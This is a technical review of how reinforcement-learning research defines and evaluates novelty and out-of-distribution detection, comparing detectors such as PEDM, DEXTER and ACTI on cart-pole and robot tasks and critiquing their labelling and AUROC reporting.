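Open-world research studies agents in environments whose rules may change without warning. The US defence research agency DARPA created a programme for this research called SAIL-ON ("Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty"). To test agents, researchers built versions of Monopoly, an Angry Birds-style game and several grid worlds.

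In the DARPA-funded *NovGrid* project, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) define novelty as a "sudden change to the mechanics or properties of environment". Formally, one MDP, M, changes into another, M′. They distinguish this from an outlier, which departs from a distribution that stays the same. A permanent change in gravity would therefore be a novelty, but a single strange reading would not.

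NovGrid adds such changes to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks with doors, keys and lava. Balloch and colleagues sort them partly by their effect on the best solution:

- A **barrier** makes it longer, as when a door that needed one key starts to need two.
- A **shortcut** makes it shorter, as when a locked door becomes unlocked.
- A **delta** leaves its length the same, as when a different key opens the door.

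The change may not be visible. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains, in a later account of NovGrid, that the agent has to experience the novelty to become aware of it. A yellow key looks the same after it stops working. If the change is a shortcut, such as a door that is now unlocked, the agent may never find out, because fetching the key still leads to the goal. Its reward doesn't fall, so a monitor that detects only falling rewards would miss the change.

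To test adaptation, Balloch and colleagues trained an agent for 500,000 steps with one of two keys working, then switched which key worked. Before any further learning, the trained agent scored only 0.053, compared with 0 for an agent acting at random. It reached 0.22 after one episode of learning and levelled off at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 steps. The agent had no special mechanism for detecting the change and just kept learning from its rewards. The result serves mainly as a baseline because it covers one type of agent and one change.

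Unlike continual learning, which also tests whether an agent remembers earlier tasks, NovGrid tests only performance under the current rules. It also excludes changes to the agent's goals and rewards, though one of its examples seems to contradict this. In the 2025 account, the agent loses 1 point for stepping on lava before the novelty, but lava is safe afterwards, so the reward changes along with the rules.

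### Detecting novelty with a world model

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) uses "novelty" in NovGrid's sense and contrasts it with one-off errors, which it calls anomalies. But it also describes novelty detection as a form of anomaly detection, using "anomaly" in a broader sense.

Their detector uses a world model, a network that predicts what the agent will see next. The model encodes the current situation from two inputs, the current image and a memory of the history. Let K(input) stand for the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between this full encoding and one based only on the named input. The detector treats an observation as normal if

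K(history) ≤ K(neither) − K(image)

The left side is small when the history alone predicts the situation well. The right side measures how much the image alone improves on having neither input. With made-up values of 0.5 for history, 2 for image and 10 for neither, the condition holds because 0.5 is less than 10 − 2 = 8. If a door vanishes and the values become 7, 5 and 9, the detector flags the observation because 7 exceeds 9 − 5 = 4. This test doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, so it can be used without knowing roughly how large the changes will be.

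Zollicoffer and colleagues compared this method with Danesh and Fern's earlier detector. One of the tasks was a version of cart-pole in which the agent receives camera images. Delays are in steps, and "AUC" presumably means the AUROC:

| Change in cart-pole | World model: delay | World model: AUC | Danesh and Fern: delay | Danesh and Fern: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low noise | 24.1 | 0.853 | 3.67 | at least 0.99 |
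| High noise | 2.86 | at least 0.99 | 3.33 | 0.923 |
| Low damping | 20.2 | 0.784 | 5.33 | 0.543 |
| High damping | 25.0 | 0.770 | 1.66 | 0.520 |

The older detector has much shorter delays in most rows, but its false-positive rate on this task was as high as 68%, compared with at most 1% for the world model. A detector with so many false alarms will also raise an alarm soon after a real change, even if it cannot detect the change. This probably explains the delay of 1.66 steps for high damping, where an AUC of 0.520 is close to chance.

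Another experiment shows how easily the meanings of "novelty" can be confused. An agent learned to walk from the left side of a grid, through a door, to a goal on the right, so it had little reason to look at the back of the door. The researchers then disabled the goal and counted only contact with this fake goal as novel. The detector also flagged the back of the door, and its accuracy was 0.49. When they trained the agent from both sides, accuracy rose to 0.91.

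The agent had rarely seen the back of the door, so it was novel in the sense used in exploration, but the rules had not changed. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the alarm technically correct but not what the designer intended. A novelty bonus during training might have prevented the alarm by encouraging the agent to look behind the door.

### Generalizing to other environments

An agent can also cope with a changed environment without detecting the change or learning from it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers "zero-shot" tests, in which the agent gets no additional training in the test environments and no data from them. Like Müller and colleagues, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues describe related tasks with a contextual MDP. The agent trains on one set of contexts, such as level layouts or values of gravity, and is tested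 on another.

A context can be new to an agent without being OOD. In Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, agents usually train on 200 levels of a game and are then tested on its full range of levels. Nearly all the test levels are new to the agent, but they come from the same generator as the training levels. Kirk and colleagues reserve OOD for test environments from a different distribution, as when a robot trains in simulation and then works in the real world.

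A common measure is the generalization gap:

gap = average return in training contexts − average return in test contexts

Return is the total reward in an episode. Suppose two agents learn to balance the pole with gravity between 9 and 11 and are tested at 14.7. The first gets a return of 480 in training and 400 in the test, a gap of 80. The second gets 60 and 58, a gap of only 2, but it is hardly balancing the pole. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging agents mainly by test performance, with the gap as an additional measure. A gap of zero can also mean that the test environments happened to be easier.

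Their framework keeps the context fixed within an episode, so it covers an episode that starts with stronger gravity but not one in which a sensor fails halfway through, as in Danesh and Fern's tests.

### The pole in each research line

The table applies the four approaches to the six changes, for an agent trained only under the standard settings. For the trajectory ratio, the training data come from before the change and the real runs from after it.

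| Change | Does the agent earn a larger exploration bonus? | Which factor of the trajectory ratio differs from 1? | Is it a novelty for Balloch and colleagues? | Is it an OOD environment for Kirk and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Only for readings it has rarely received | The policy factor, if the trajectory records true angles | Yes, because sensors count as part of the environment | Yes |
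| Stronger gravity | Only once the pole reaches rarely visited states | The dynamics factor | Yes | Yes |
| Larger starting angle | Yes, at first | Neither, since the formula assumes the same starting states | Unclear: the physics is the same, but a moved goal counts | Yes |
| Weak motor | As with gravity | The dynamics factor | Yes, a change in the effect of actions | Yes |
| Different reward | No | Neither | No | Yes |
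| Policy update | Yes, for positions far from the centre | The policy factor | No | No |

The research lines differ most clearly in how they classify a policy update. In offline learning, it is a standard case of distribution shift, but researchers who look for changes in the environment do not count it as a novelty or an OOD environment.

### "The agent is robust to distribution shift"

Suppose the developer of a pole-balancing agent makes this claim. In exploration research, it could mean that the agent keeps learning while an exploration bonus changes which states it visits. The developer should then report the bonus separately from the reward for balancing the pole, because a high total could come from the bonus alone. Visit counts would show whether the agent had reached new states.

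In offline learning, the claim would mean that the new policy works well in states and with actions that the log hardly covers. To test this, the developer should run the new policy in the *same* environment that produced the log and compare its reward with the old policy's. The two policies must also differ in the states they visit or the actions they take, since a policy that copies the logged behavior faces almost no shift.

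An open-world researcher would expect the agent to recover from a lasting change in the rules. To show this, the developer would change the rules at a time unknown to the agent and report the initial drop in reward, the number of steps to recovery and the final performance. If the developer also claims that the agent detects the change, they would need to report the detection delay and the rate of false alarms in unchanged runs.

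For Kirk and colleagues, the agent would have to perform well in environments from a different distribution without further training. The developer should report the agent's reward in those environments, which settings differed and by how much. As Wibowo and colleagues argue, such a result supports a claim only about the kinds of change tested, so a high score at a gravity of 14.7 is not evidence that the agent can cope with a noisy sensor.

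## Sensory and semantic anomalies defined for reinforcement learning, 2023 and 2024

The early detection papers used "out-of-distribution" for broken sensors, stronger gravity and moved landing pads alike. In 2023 and 2024, two groups of researchers tried to separate these cases. Both borrowed the terms Yang and colleagues set out for image classification and replaced the labels with the transition dynamics.

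### OOD as a change in the dynamics

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, argue that sensor noise alone does not make a situation OOD. They treat it as covariate shift, which existing methods for detecting noisy sensors already handle. They wanted a reinforcement learning equivalent of new classes appearing in classification. This is hard to define because many policies can be equally good, so a situation has no single correct answer to serve as its label.

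In their definition, a "semantic perturbation" turns the training MDP into a different MDP. Samples from the training MDP are in-distribution, and samples from the perturbed one are OOD. They first say that the perturbation can affect "any aspect of an MDP", which would include the reward and the starting states, but then argue that it should change the transition function. Under this narrower condition, stronger gravity can make samples OOD, but a change to the reward alone can't.

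Interference with the agent's actions, such as a weak motor, also counts as a semantic anomaly, because the same command then leads to a different next state.

Haider and colleagues reserve "OOD" for severe perturbations. The detector should raise an alarm after a severe perturbation, which they expect to hurt the agent's performance, but not after a minor one, when the agent should perform as usual. Whether a change counts as OOD therefore depends partly on the agent, because a robust agent may cope with a change that a weaker one cannot. In their cart-pole tests, the changes they classed as severe reduced the reward by only 2% on average. They acknowledge that the line between minor and severe is not always clear.

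### A detector that predicts the next state

Their detector is called PEDM, for "probabilistic ensemble dynamics model". It learns how the environment normally responds to the agent's actions and then checks whether it still responds that way:

1. The trained agent runs for 50 normal episodes, which supply a record of states, actions and next states.
2. Five neural networks learn from 90% of this record. Given a state and an action, each network predicts a bell curve for every number in the next state.
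3. In deployment, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, or 1,000 in total.
4. It calculates the mean squared difference between each prediction and the actual next state. The smallest difference is the anomaly score, and a score above a threshold raises an alarm.

Suppose the state is a single number and three draws of the next state are 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4. If the actual next state is 2.1, the score is 0. If it is 3.0, the squared differences are 1.00, 0.81 and 0.36, so the score is 0.36. Because the score is the smallest squared difference, one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal.

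PEDM takes the agent's action as an input, unlike Danesh and Fern's detector. This helps when a robust agent compensates for a weak motor and keeps the pole in familiar positions. A detector that checks only positions may then find nothing unusual, but PEDM can still detect that each push moved the cart less than predicted.

Haider and colleagues tested changes in body mass, outside forces and three kinds of interference with actions. Minor changes altered the original values by 1%, and severe ones by up to 100%, with weak or strong outside forces to match. The table gives average AUROCs for cart-pole, a simulated running figure and two robot arms:

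| Task | PEDM, severe changes | Best competing detector, severe changes | PEDM, minor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Running figure (HalfCheetah) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Pushing arm (Pusher) | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| Reaching arm (Reacher) | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

PEDM performed close to chance on minor changes, which Haider and colleagues consider acceptable because these changes hardly affected the agent's reward. Several competing detectors did much worse than chance, including one with an AUROC of 0.23 on cart-pole. This happened because the agent briefly moves into a stable position at the start of each episode. These early states are rare in the training data, so detectors that flag rare states give them high scores. But the anomaly starts at a random later time, so most of the early states count as normal.

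Haider and colleagues also used disagreement among the predictions as the score. On cart-pole, its AUROC was 0.49, compared with 0.96 for prediction error. They suspect that the five networks often make similar wrong predictions with high confidence. The earliest detectors for agents also relied on disagreement, but about the value of actions.

PEDM detected many sensor faults too. In Danesh and Fern's cart-pole tests, its AUROC was 1.00 for random noise, 0.96 for a miscalibrated sensor and 0.89 for a dead one, but only 0.57 for gradual drift. A PEDM alarm therefore doesn't show whether the change is semantic as its designers define the term.

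A detected change may also be harmless. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a robot arm to move a box and then replaced the box with a sphere. PEDM distinguished steps with the sphere from steps with the box with an AUROC of 0.98. They then counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a dangerous drop. PEDM caught 81% of the preventable accidents, but its false-positive rate was 98%. Most of those false alarms came from runs with the sphere, so they would be correct under the first criterion.

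### The three definitions of 2024

Nasvytis and colleagues kept the 2023 idea of a semantic anomaly and added two definitions around it:

- **Sensory anomaly detection** is the task of identifying changes that alter the agent's observations but leave the environment's dynamics alone. Such a change may turn an MDP into a partially observable one.
- **Semantic anomaly detection** is the task of identifying changes to the transition function, P(S′|S,A).
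- **Generalized out-of-distribution detection** is the task of identifying any anomaly in the environment, including both of these kinds.

They mainly object that the 2023 definition has no meaningful term for detecting faults in observations, although much of the earlier work had studied this. Their example is a self-driving car trained in normal conditions that drives into a heavy hailstorm. The ice interferes with the camera images, which is a sensory anomaly, and makes the road slippery, which is a semantic one. They want terms for both problems and a detector that can find both.

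The complaint is slightly unfair because Haider and colleagues do mention "covariate shift detection" and "sensory anomalies" in their introduction, although they don't define either for an MDP.

Nasvytis and colleagues have a different objection to Danesh and Fern's sensor-injected and dynamics-injected anomalies. They accept the distinction, but these names don't match the vocabulary used outside reinforcement learning. They also point out that the "semantic" anomaly of 2023 is in effect a new name for the dynamics-injected one. The three papers therefore divide the cases in much the same place and differ mainly in what they call OOD:

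| Case | Danesh and Fern | Haider and colleagues (2023) | Nasvytis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck sensor | OOD dynamics, sensor-injected | Covariate shift, not OOD | Sensory anomaly |
| Much stronger gravity | OOD dynamics, dynamics-injected | OOD | Semantic anomaly |
| The task of detecting either | OOD dynamics detection | Anomaly detection | Generalized OOD detection |

Yang and colleagues use "OOD detection" only for detecting new classes, so it is narrower than their "generalized OOD detection". Nasvytis and colleagues define no such narrower term for agents and often drop the word "generalized", so their "OOD detection" can include detecting broken sensors.

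The terms have spread quickly. *DEEDEE* adopts all three terms, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) credits Nasvytis and colleagues with the two classes of anomaly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the two classes with a car, where moving from daytime to night-time driving is a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction is a semantic one.

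### The same noise in a different order

Nasvytis and colleagues also argued that existing tests were unrealistic. Most added fresh random noise at every step or made one fixed change, such as stronger gravity. But a smudge on a camera lens causes similar errors in successive readings, so they built tests in which the noise stays the same size but becomes correlated over time.

For example, an angle sensor might make errors of 0.8°, −1.1°, 0.3°, −0.4° and 1.0°. Put in the order −1.1°, −0.4°, 0.3°, 0.8°, 1.0°, the same five errors have the same average and spread, but each is now closer to the one before. The tests produce this effect with an autoregressive model, whose simplest version is

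Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where Yₜ is the noise at step t, εₜ is a fresh random error and φ sets how much of the previous noise carries over. With φ = 0 the errors are independent. With φ = 0.95, the value in the paper's illustrations, the noise changes slowly. Keeping its overall size constant then requires fresh errors only √(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31 times as large as before. A second version links each error to the one two steps earlier.

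The noise enters in three places:

- In **ARTS** (autoregressive time series), the agent receives nothing but the noise, as one number per step.
- In **ARNO** (autoregressive noised observation), the environment computes the true next state, and the noise distorts what the agent receives. This is the sensory case.
- In **ARNS** (autoregressive noised state), the noise alters the true state before the environment computes the next one. This is the semantic case, since the pole itself moves differently.

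In the control tasks, the agents trained with independent noise, so noise alone was not an anomaly. The noise became correlated at a random point in each episode and stayed correlated until the end.

The ARNS test fits the definition of a semantic anomaly a little awkwardly. The disturbance has the same distribution as before at the step where the correlation begins, but later disturbances resemble earlier ones, so the next state depends on the history of the noise as well as on the current state and action. P(S′|S,A) does not include that history unless the state includes the noise.

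To find such changes, Nasvytis and colleagues built DEXTER ("Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations"). For each number in the observation, it takes the last ten readings and computes a large set of statistics, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive readings. An isolation forest then scores these statistics by splitting the data at random values and counting how many splits it takes to separate a case from the rest. If ten values range from 1 to 10 and another is 50, a random first split between 1 and 50 isolates the 50 about 82% of the time. DEXTER averages the scores from all the numbers in the observation.

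The AUROCs below cover both versions of the correlation and, for the control tasks, three noise levels:

| Test | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone, correlation over one step | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Noise alone, correlation over two steps | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Cart-pole, noise on observations | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| Cart-pole, noise on states | 0.73 to 0.88 | 0.56 to 0.66 |
| Reaching arm, one-step correlation on observations | 0.67 to 0.97 | 0.81 to 0.87 |
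| Reaching arm, noise on states | 0.51 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.55 |

PEDM's result on noise alone is expected, given its design. When the training noise is independent, the current reading contains no information about the next one, so a network can at best predict the usual average and spread. Correlated noise of the same size has the same average and spread, so the prediction errors look the same as before and the AUROC stays near 0.5.

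This simplest test shows that one-step prediction can miss a change, but it doesn't show that detecting the change requires DEXTER. A general change-point detector from statistics scored 0.79 and 0.77 on the same test, even though it was designed to find changes in the mean. DEXTER's results were also much less convincing on the reaching arm when the noise affected the states.

### Severe changes and reversed scores

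Nasvytis and colleagues also ran both detectors on Haider and colleagues' standard changes, using cart-pole and the reaching arm. PEDM had the higher AUROC for nine of the ten severe changes, and DEXTER for nine of the ten minor ones. With a strong outside force on the pole, PEDM's AUROC was 1.00 and DEXTER's was 0.56.

They also combined each detector with CUSUM to decide when to raise an alarm. Under the same strong force, the PEDM version took 1.1 steps on average to raise an alarm. The DEXTER version averaged 200 steps, the value recorded when no alarm is raised. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute such differences to DEXTER's need for a longer series of readings and suggest using both detectors together.

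DEXTER's lead on minor changes may be partly an effect of how they report the results. They give every AUROC as

max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

so a detector that usually scores *normal* cases higher gets credit for the separation. An AUROC of 0.23 becomes 0.77. The detector that scored 0.23 on minor cart-pole changes in Haider and colleagues' tests was an isolation forest, which is also the method inside DEXTER. DEXTER's reported scores on minor cart-pole changes lie between 0.72 and 0.76. It is possible that DEXTER, too, gave its highest scores to the unusual but normal start of each episode, and that the formula turned this failure into an apparent success. That would also explain the odd result that its AUROC was higher for minor changes than for most severe ones. Nasvytis and colleagues don't report which scores they reversed, so this remains a guess.

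The paper describes the rule as a two-sided test, because an anomaly could make scores unusually high or unusually low. But the formula picks the better direction after the anomalies are known. Someone running the detector has to choose a direction beforehand, or flag both extremes and accept more false alarms.

This problem is less likely to affect the result of 0.89 on noise alone. The CUSUM version of DEXTER raises an alarm only when *high* scores accumulate, and in this test it did so after an average of 19.8 steps, compared with 200 for the CUSUM version of PEDM. DEXTER's scores therefore probably did rise after the change.

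Even so, the detection times may look better than they should. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes, but their published algorithm stops the running sum from falling below zero only in deployment, not when the threshold is set. If three successive scores differ from the average by −1, −1 and +1.5, the sum ends at −0.5 without this floor and at 1.5 with it. A threshold set without the floor may therefore be too low for deployment, which would cause extra false alarms and earlier detections.

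### Are changed dynamics like new labels?

Nasvytis and colleagues call semantic anomalies "very similar" to semantic shift in classification. Yang and colleagues, whose framework they adapt, had distinguished many agents from classifiers. In one remark, Yang and colleagues describe OOD detection as finding cases to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". An image classifier should usually generalize to a change of style or lighting, so it only needs to reject new classes. But many agents, such as those that play games, are not meant to work outside their training environment, so Yang and colleagues say that "distribution" should refer to the inputs, P(X), for these agents.

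This remark makes sensor noise central to OOD detection for such agents, whereas the 2023 definition excludes it. Stronger gravity does not affect P(X) at the first reading, but Yang and colleagues also say that such an agent should refuse to act in any environment that differs from the training one. That would include an environment with stronger gravity, so their formula is narrower than their description here.

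The comparison with labels has a more basic weakness. A cat-and-dog classifier has no correct answer for a fox, so declining to answer is sensible. When gravity increases, a pole-balancing agent still has the same two pushes to choose from, and one is usually better. If it doesn't push, the pole falls. In the older terms, stronger gravity is closer to concept shift.

The analogy is defensible because the dynamics determine what an action does, so when they change, some of what the agent learned about its actions is no longer true. Better sensors would not correct this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes a semantic shift as a gap in knowledge for this kind of reason. The analogy also works better for severe changes, after which no available action may succeed. But the resemblance is loose, and results about detecting new classes shouldn't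 be expected to carry over to changes in physics.

### Reward, starting state and policy

The third definition covers any anomaly in the environment but lists only two kinds, and some changes fit neither. For example, a new reward or an unusual starting state alters neither the observations nor the transition function.

*Domain Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Haider, Schmoeller Roza and colleagues, 2021) had already presented a framework that could include both sensory and semantic anomalies. It sorted hazards for a warehouse robot, such as multiple goals or an unusual starting position, by the parts of the MDP they affect. The terms "sensory" and "semantic" are easier to remember than this classification, but they cover less.

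Usage varies even within one research group. In their 2024 robot-arm tests, Haider and colleagues call all five changes "semantic perturbations", including one that only starts the box near the edge of the table. That change does not alter the physics, so it would not meet their 2023 condition that a semantic perturbation should shift the transition function.

The distinction seems to affect which detector works better. When the box started near the edge, a detector that compares each state with the closest states in the training data had an AUROC of 0.83, and PEDM had 0.77. When the box was 20 times heavier, PEDM was slightly better, at 0.78 to 0.76. Haider and colleagues explain that PEDM responds to the dynamics, which are still fairly predictable from an unusual position.

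Müller and colleagues and the 2024 robot-arm study both point out that a deployed agent usually receives no reward signal. A detector that never receives the reward can't detect a change in it, which is a practical reason to leave reward out of the detector's task. A vocabulary for shifts still needs a term for such a change.

A policy update is not an environmental anomaly under any of these definitions. In 2024, Haider and colleagues distinguished situations that are unknown because the environment changed from those that are unknown because the agent never explored them. A new policy that takes the cart far from the centre can produce the second kind without any change in the environment.

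### A faulty sensor or a weak motor?

The 2024 definitions depend on whether the observations or the dynamics changed. An agent that receives only observations can't always tell.

A semantic anomaly and a sensory anomaly can produce the same record of actions and readings, and no detector could then tell them apart using that record alone. For example, a cart without a pole starts at rest at the centre of a frictionless track, and a series of pushes would normally take it to 10 cm. If the motor delivers 70% of its usual force, a semantic anomaly, the cart reaches 7 cm and the sensor correctly reports 7 cm. If the motor works but the sensor reports only 70% of the true distance and speed, a sensory anomaly, the cart reaches 10 cm and the sensor again reports 7 cm. The agent chooses its pushes from the readings, so it makes the same pushes and receives the same readings throughout both cases.

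More information can help distinguish a faulty sensor from a weakened motor. If the fault begins when the cart is already 10 cm from the centre, the faulty sensor's reading drops suddenly to 7 cm, whereas a weakened motor causes no such jump. If the cart carried a pole, an accurate angle sensor would also show that weaker pushes tilt the pole less. Müller and colleagues state the necessary condition in their formal version of the problem, where the agent must infer a hidden context "under the assumption of identifiability", which means that different contexts must produce different data.

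Partial observability doesn't separate sensory from semantic anomalies either. The 2023 and 2024 papers associate it with sensory anomalies, because noise hides the true state, but Haider and colleagues explain in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a perturbation to a hidden property can also make an environment partially observable. For example, an agent can learn the effects of constant gravity without measuring it, but once gravity can vary, the position and speed of the pole no longer contain everything the agent needs to know.

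Test results also suggest that the two kinds of anomaly have similar effects. PEDM responds to both. *DEEDEE* reports detecting many types of anomaly with only two simple features, and suggests from this that these types affect trajectories in related ways. This similarity helps a detector that only has to raise an alarm, but it makes the cause harder to identify.

The best reply for Nasvytis and colleagues is that their definitions classify the change itself, so the agent doesn't have to work out which kind it faces. A researcher who adds noise to a simulated camera knows that the dynamics are intact. Generalized OOD detection then only involves detecting whether something is wrong, so a single alarm for the cart's 7 cm reading would be correct whether the observations or the dynamics had changed.

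This answer works well for designing and reporting tests, but it is less helpful to someone who has to respond to the alarm. In the hailstorm, clearing the camera would restore the images but leave the road slippery. A developer who wants the alarm to guide a repair needs to test whether the detector can tell the two kinds of anomaly apart, as well as report how well it detects each.

### The pole under the 2023 and 2024 definitions

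The table applies both sets of definitions to the six changes, using the narrower 2023 condition that OOD requires a change in the transition function. The last column gives PEDM's likely response, inferred from how PEDM works.

| Change | OOD for Haider and colleagues (2023)? | Type for Nasvytis and colleagues | Would PEDM's score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | No, covariate shift | Sensory | Yes, because readings jump away from the predictions |
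| Stronger gravity | Yes, if severe | Semantic | Yes, once the pole leans far enough |
| Larger starting angle | No | Neither | Only if the networks predict poorly from unfamiliar states |
| Weak motor | Yes, if severe | Semantic | Yes, from the first push |
| Different reward | No | Neither | No, because reward is not an input |
| Policy update | No | Neither | Only for combinations of state and push that are rare in the old runs |

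Danesh and Fern would call the three changes that Nasvytis and colleagues classify as sensory or semantic OOD dynamics anomalies. In this example, the 2024 terms rename the groups but keep the same cases in each. The 2023 definition moves sensor noise out of the OOD group, although PEDM would probably still raise an alarm for it.

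## How the definition of an anomaly affects detector scores, 2025 and 2026

To calculate an AUROC, researchers must label each case as normal or anomalous. Different definitions of "anomalous" lead to different labels, so the same detector scores can produce different AUROCs.

Suppose the cart's motor develops a fault after step 4 that weakens only its pushes to the right. At steps 4 and 8, the cart is also far from the centre, where it rarely went in training. A detector scores eight steps, with higher scores for stranger ones:

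| Step | Push | Score | Rare state? | Altered transition? | After the fault began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Right | 4 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Left | 2 | No | No | No |
| 4 | Right | 6 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | Right | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Left | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 | Right | 7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Left | 5 | Yes | No | Yes |

The AUROC is 0.67 if the anomalies are the rare states, 1 if they are the altered transitions, and 0.81 if they are all the steps after the fault began. Researchers can also label the whole episode anomalous, but then the normal scores have to come from another episode.

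### Rare states and changed environments

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, call a transition OOD if its probability in deployment differs from its probability in training. They distinguish two types:

- In **state-based OOD execution**, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training, or one where the outcome of its actions is inherently uncertain.
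- In **environment-based OOD execution**, the transition function differs from the one in training.

A rare state can therefore be OOD even when the environment hasn't changed. One example is a high speed in a pendulum task, which a trained policy seldom reaches. The 2023 and 2024 definitions require a change in the environment, so they don't cover such states.

Their formal condition is broader than their opening definition. Comparing transition probabilities directly would miss states where the outcome is equally random in training and deployment, so they use

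Pr(average next state in training ≠ actual next state) > δ

where δ is a tolerance. Suppose a slippery patch sends the cart one unit left or right with equal probability, in both training and deployment. The average outcome is no movement, which never happens, so the condition makes every such transition OOD although its probability is the same as before.

Prashant and colleagues tested detectors on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes per task. Half the episodes used the unaltered environment, where the researchers compared scores for states they knew to be rare or familiar. The others had changed physical parameters or randomly altered actions. The table gives AUROCs for Ant, a four-legged walking robot, and for cart-pole:

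| Detector | Ant, rare states | Ant, changed parameters | Cart-pole, rare states | Cart-pole, changed parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prashant and colleagues | 0.936 | 0.860 | 0.771 | 0.737 |
| Dropout (Sedlmeier and colleagues) | 0.877 | 0.376 | 0.755 | 0.669 |
| DropConnect (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro) | 0.606 | 0.641 | 0.694 | 0.750 |

On Ant, the dropout detector recognises rare states well but does worse than chance on changed parameters. On cart-pole, DropConnect scores lowest of the three for rare states and highest for changed parameters.

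The definition also affects the main comparison. On Ant, the new detector has an overall AUROC of 0.875, compared with 0.799 for PEDM, the 2023 detector that predicts the next state. But PEDM's figure covers only changes to the environment, because Prashant and colleagues thought it inappropriate to test a detector on a task it wasn't designed for. On those changes alone, the new detector scored 0.814, which reduces its lead from 0.076 to 0.015.

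The detector uses five networks that each try to reconstruct the next state, and it raises an alarm when all five errors reach a threshold. Prashant and colleagues set the threshold so that a share δ of the errors on normal transitions fall below it. The guarantee in the paper's title is that the detector will catch a share 1 − δ of OOD transitions. This depends on errors on anomalous transitions being at least as large as those on normal ones, which normal data can't confirm.

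It also causes many false alarms, which Prashant and colleagues acknowledge come with a high guaranteed detection rate. With δ = 0.05, about 95% of normal errors reach the threshold, so the errors of all five networks would reach it in at least 75% of normal steps. The AUROCs in the table don't depend on this threshold.

### Broad definitions with simple labels

*DEEDEE* uses the 2024 terms and describes OOD detection as identifying unfamiliar environments, but its tests label individual transitions. Transitions before a fault begins count as in-distribution, and all later ones in the same episode count as OOD.

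*OOD-RL-Bench*, a set of tests for detectors, separates OOD detection from anomaly detection. It defines OOD detection as finding states, transitions, rewards or other data that diverge from the training distribution, and anomaly detection more broadly as finding any fault or event that may harm the agent's behaviour. Yang and colleagues do the reverse, treating anomaly detection as one part of generalized OOD detection. The distinction in *OOD-RL-Bench* does not affect its scores, because the benchmark calls all nine of its test faults "anomalies" and labels every step after a fault begins as anomalous.

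The broadest definition comes from *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a detector called ACTI. A deployment is OOD if "any component of the agent–environment loop" differs from the training setup. Here is how this definition and Prashant and colleagues' two types apply to the balanced pole:

| Change | Prashant and colleagues | ACTI study |
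|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Environment-based, if "state" means what the agent receives | OOD |
| Stronger gravity | Environment-based | OOD |
| Larger starting angle | State-based, if such starts were rare in training | OOD, if the starting range is part of the loop |
| Weak motor | Environment-based | OOD |
| Different reward | Neither, because the formal condition uses only transitions | OOD, though none of the study's 15 detectors uses the reward |
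| Policy update | State-based for positions far from the centre | OOD if read literally, though the study keeps each policy fixed |

Labels based on onset can also limit the score of a good detector. One of the benchmark's faults, similar to the motor fault in the opening example, changes how a simulated moon lander moves only when the main engine fires. Steps with other actions follow the normal rules, yet the benchmark labels them anomalous too.

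Suppose a detector gives every altered transition a higher score than any normal one, but can't separate the unaffected steps from normal steps. If a share f of the steps after onset are altered, its AUROC against clean steps is

f × 1 + (1 − f) × 0.5 = 0.5 + f/2

With f = 0.2, this detector would score only 0.6. The best result on this fault was PEDM's 0.636, which could be poor or close to the limit, depending on how often the main engine fired. The later ACTI study left this fault out of its moon-landing tests because, for at least one policy, the action that triggers it made up less than 20% or more than 80% of normal steps.

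### Score drift and matched-time evaluation

Labelling by onset causes another problem when a detector's scores change during normal episodes. Prediction errors, for example, may grow towards the end of an episode, or when a walking robot touches the ground. In this made-up example, the score rises by 1 per step even when nothing is wrong:

| Step | Clean episode | Fault with no effect from step 4 | Fault that adds 1.5 from step 4 |
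|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 7.5 |

A common test compares the scores after the fault starts with the earlier scores from the same episode. This test gives a perfect AUROC of 1 even for the fault with no effect, because the later scores (4, 5 and 6) are higher than the earlier ones (1, 2 and 3) in all nine pairs.

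Matched-time evaluation removes this advantage:

1. Researchers obtain two episodes with the same policy and random seed, one clean and one with the fault.
2. They take the scores after onset from the faulty episode as the anomalous cases.
3. They take the scores at the same steps of the clean episode as the normal cases.
4. They calculate the AUROC from these two groups.

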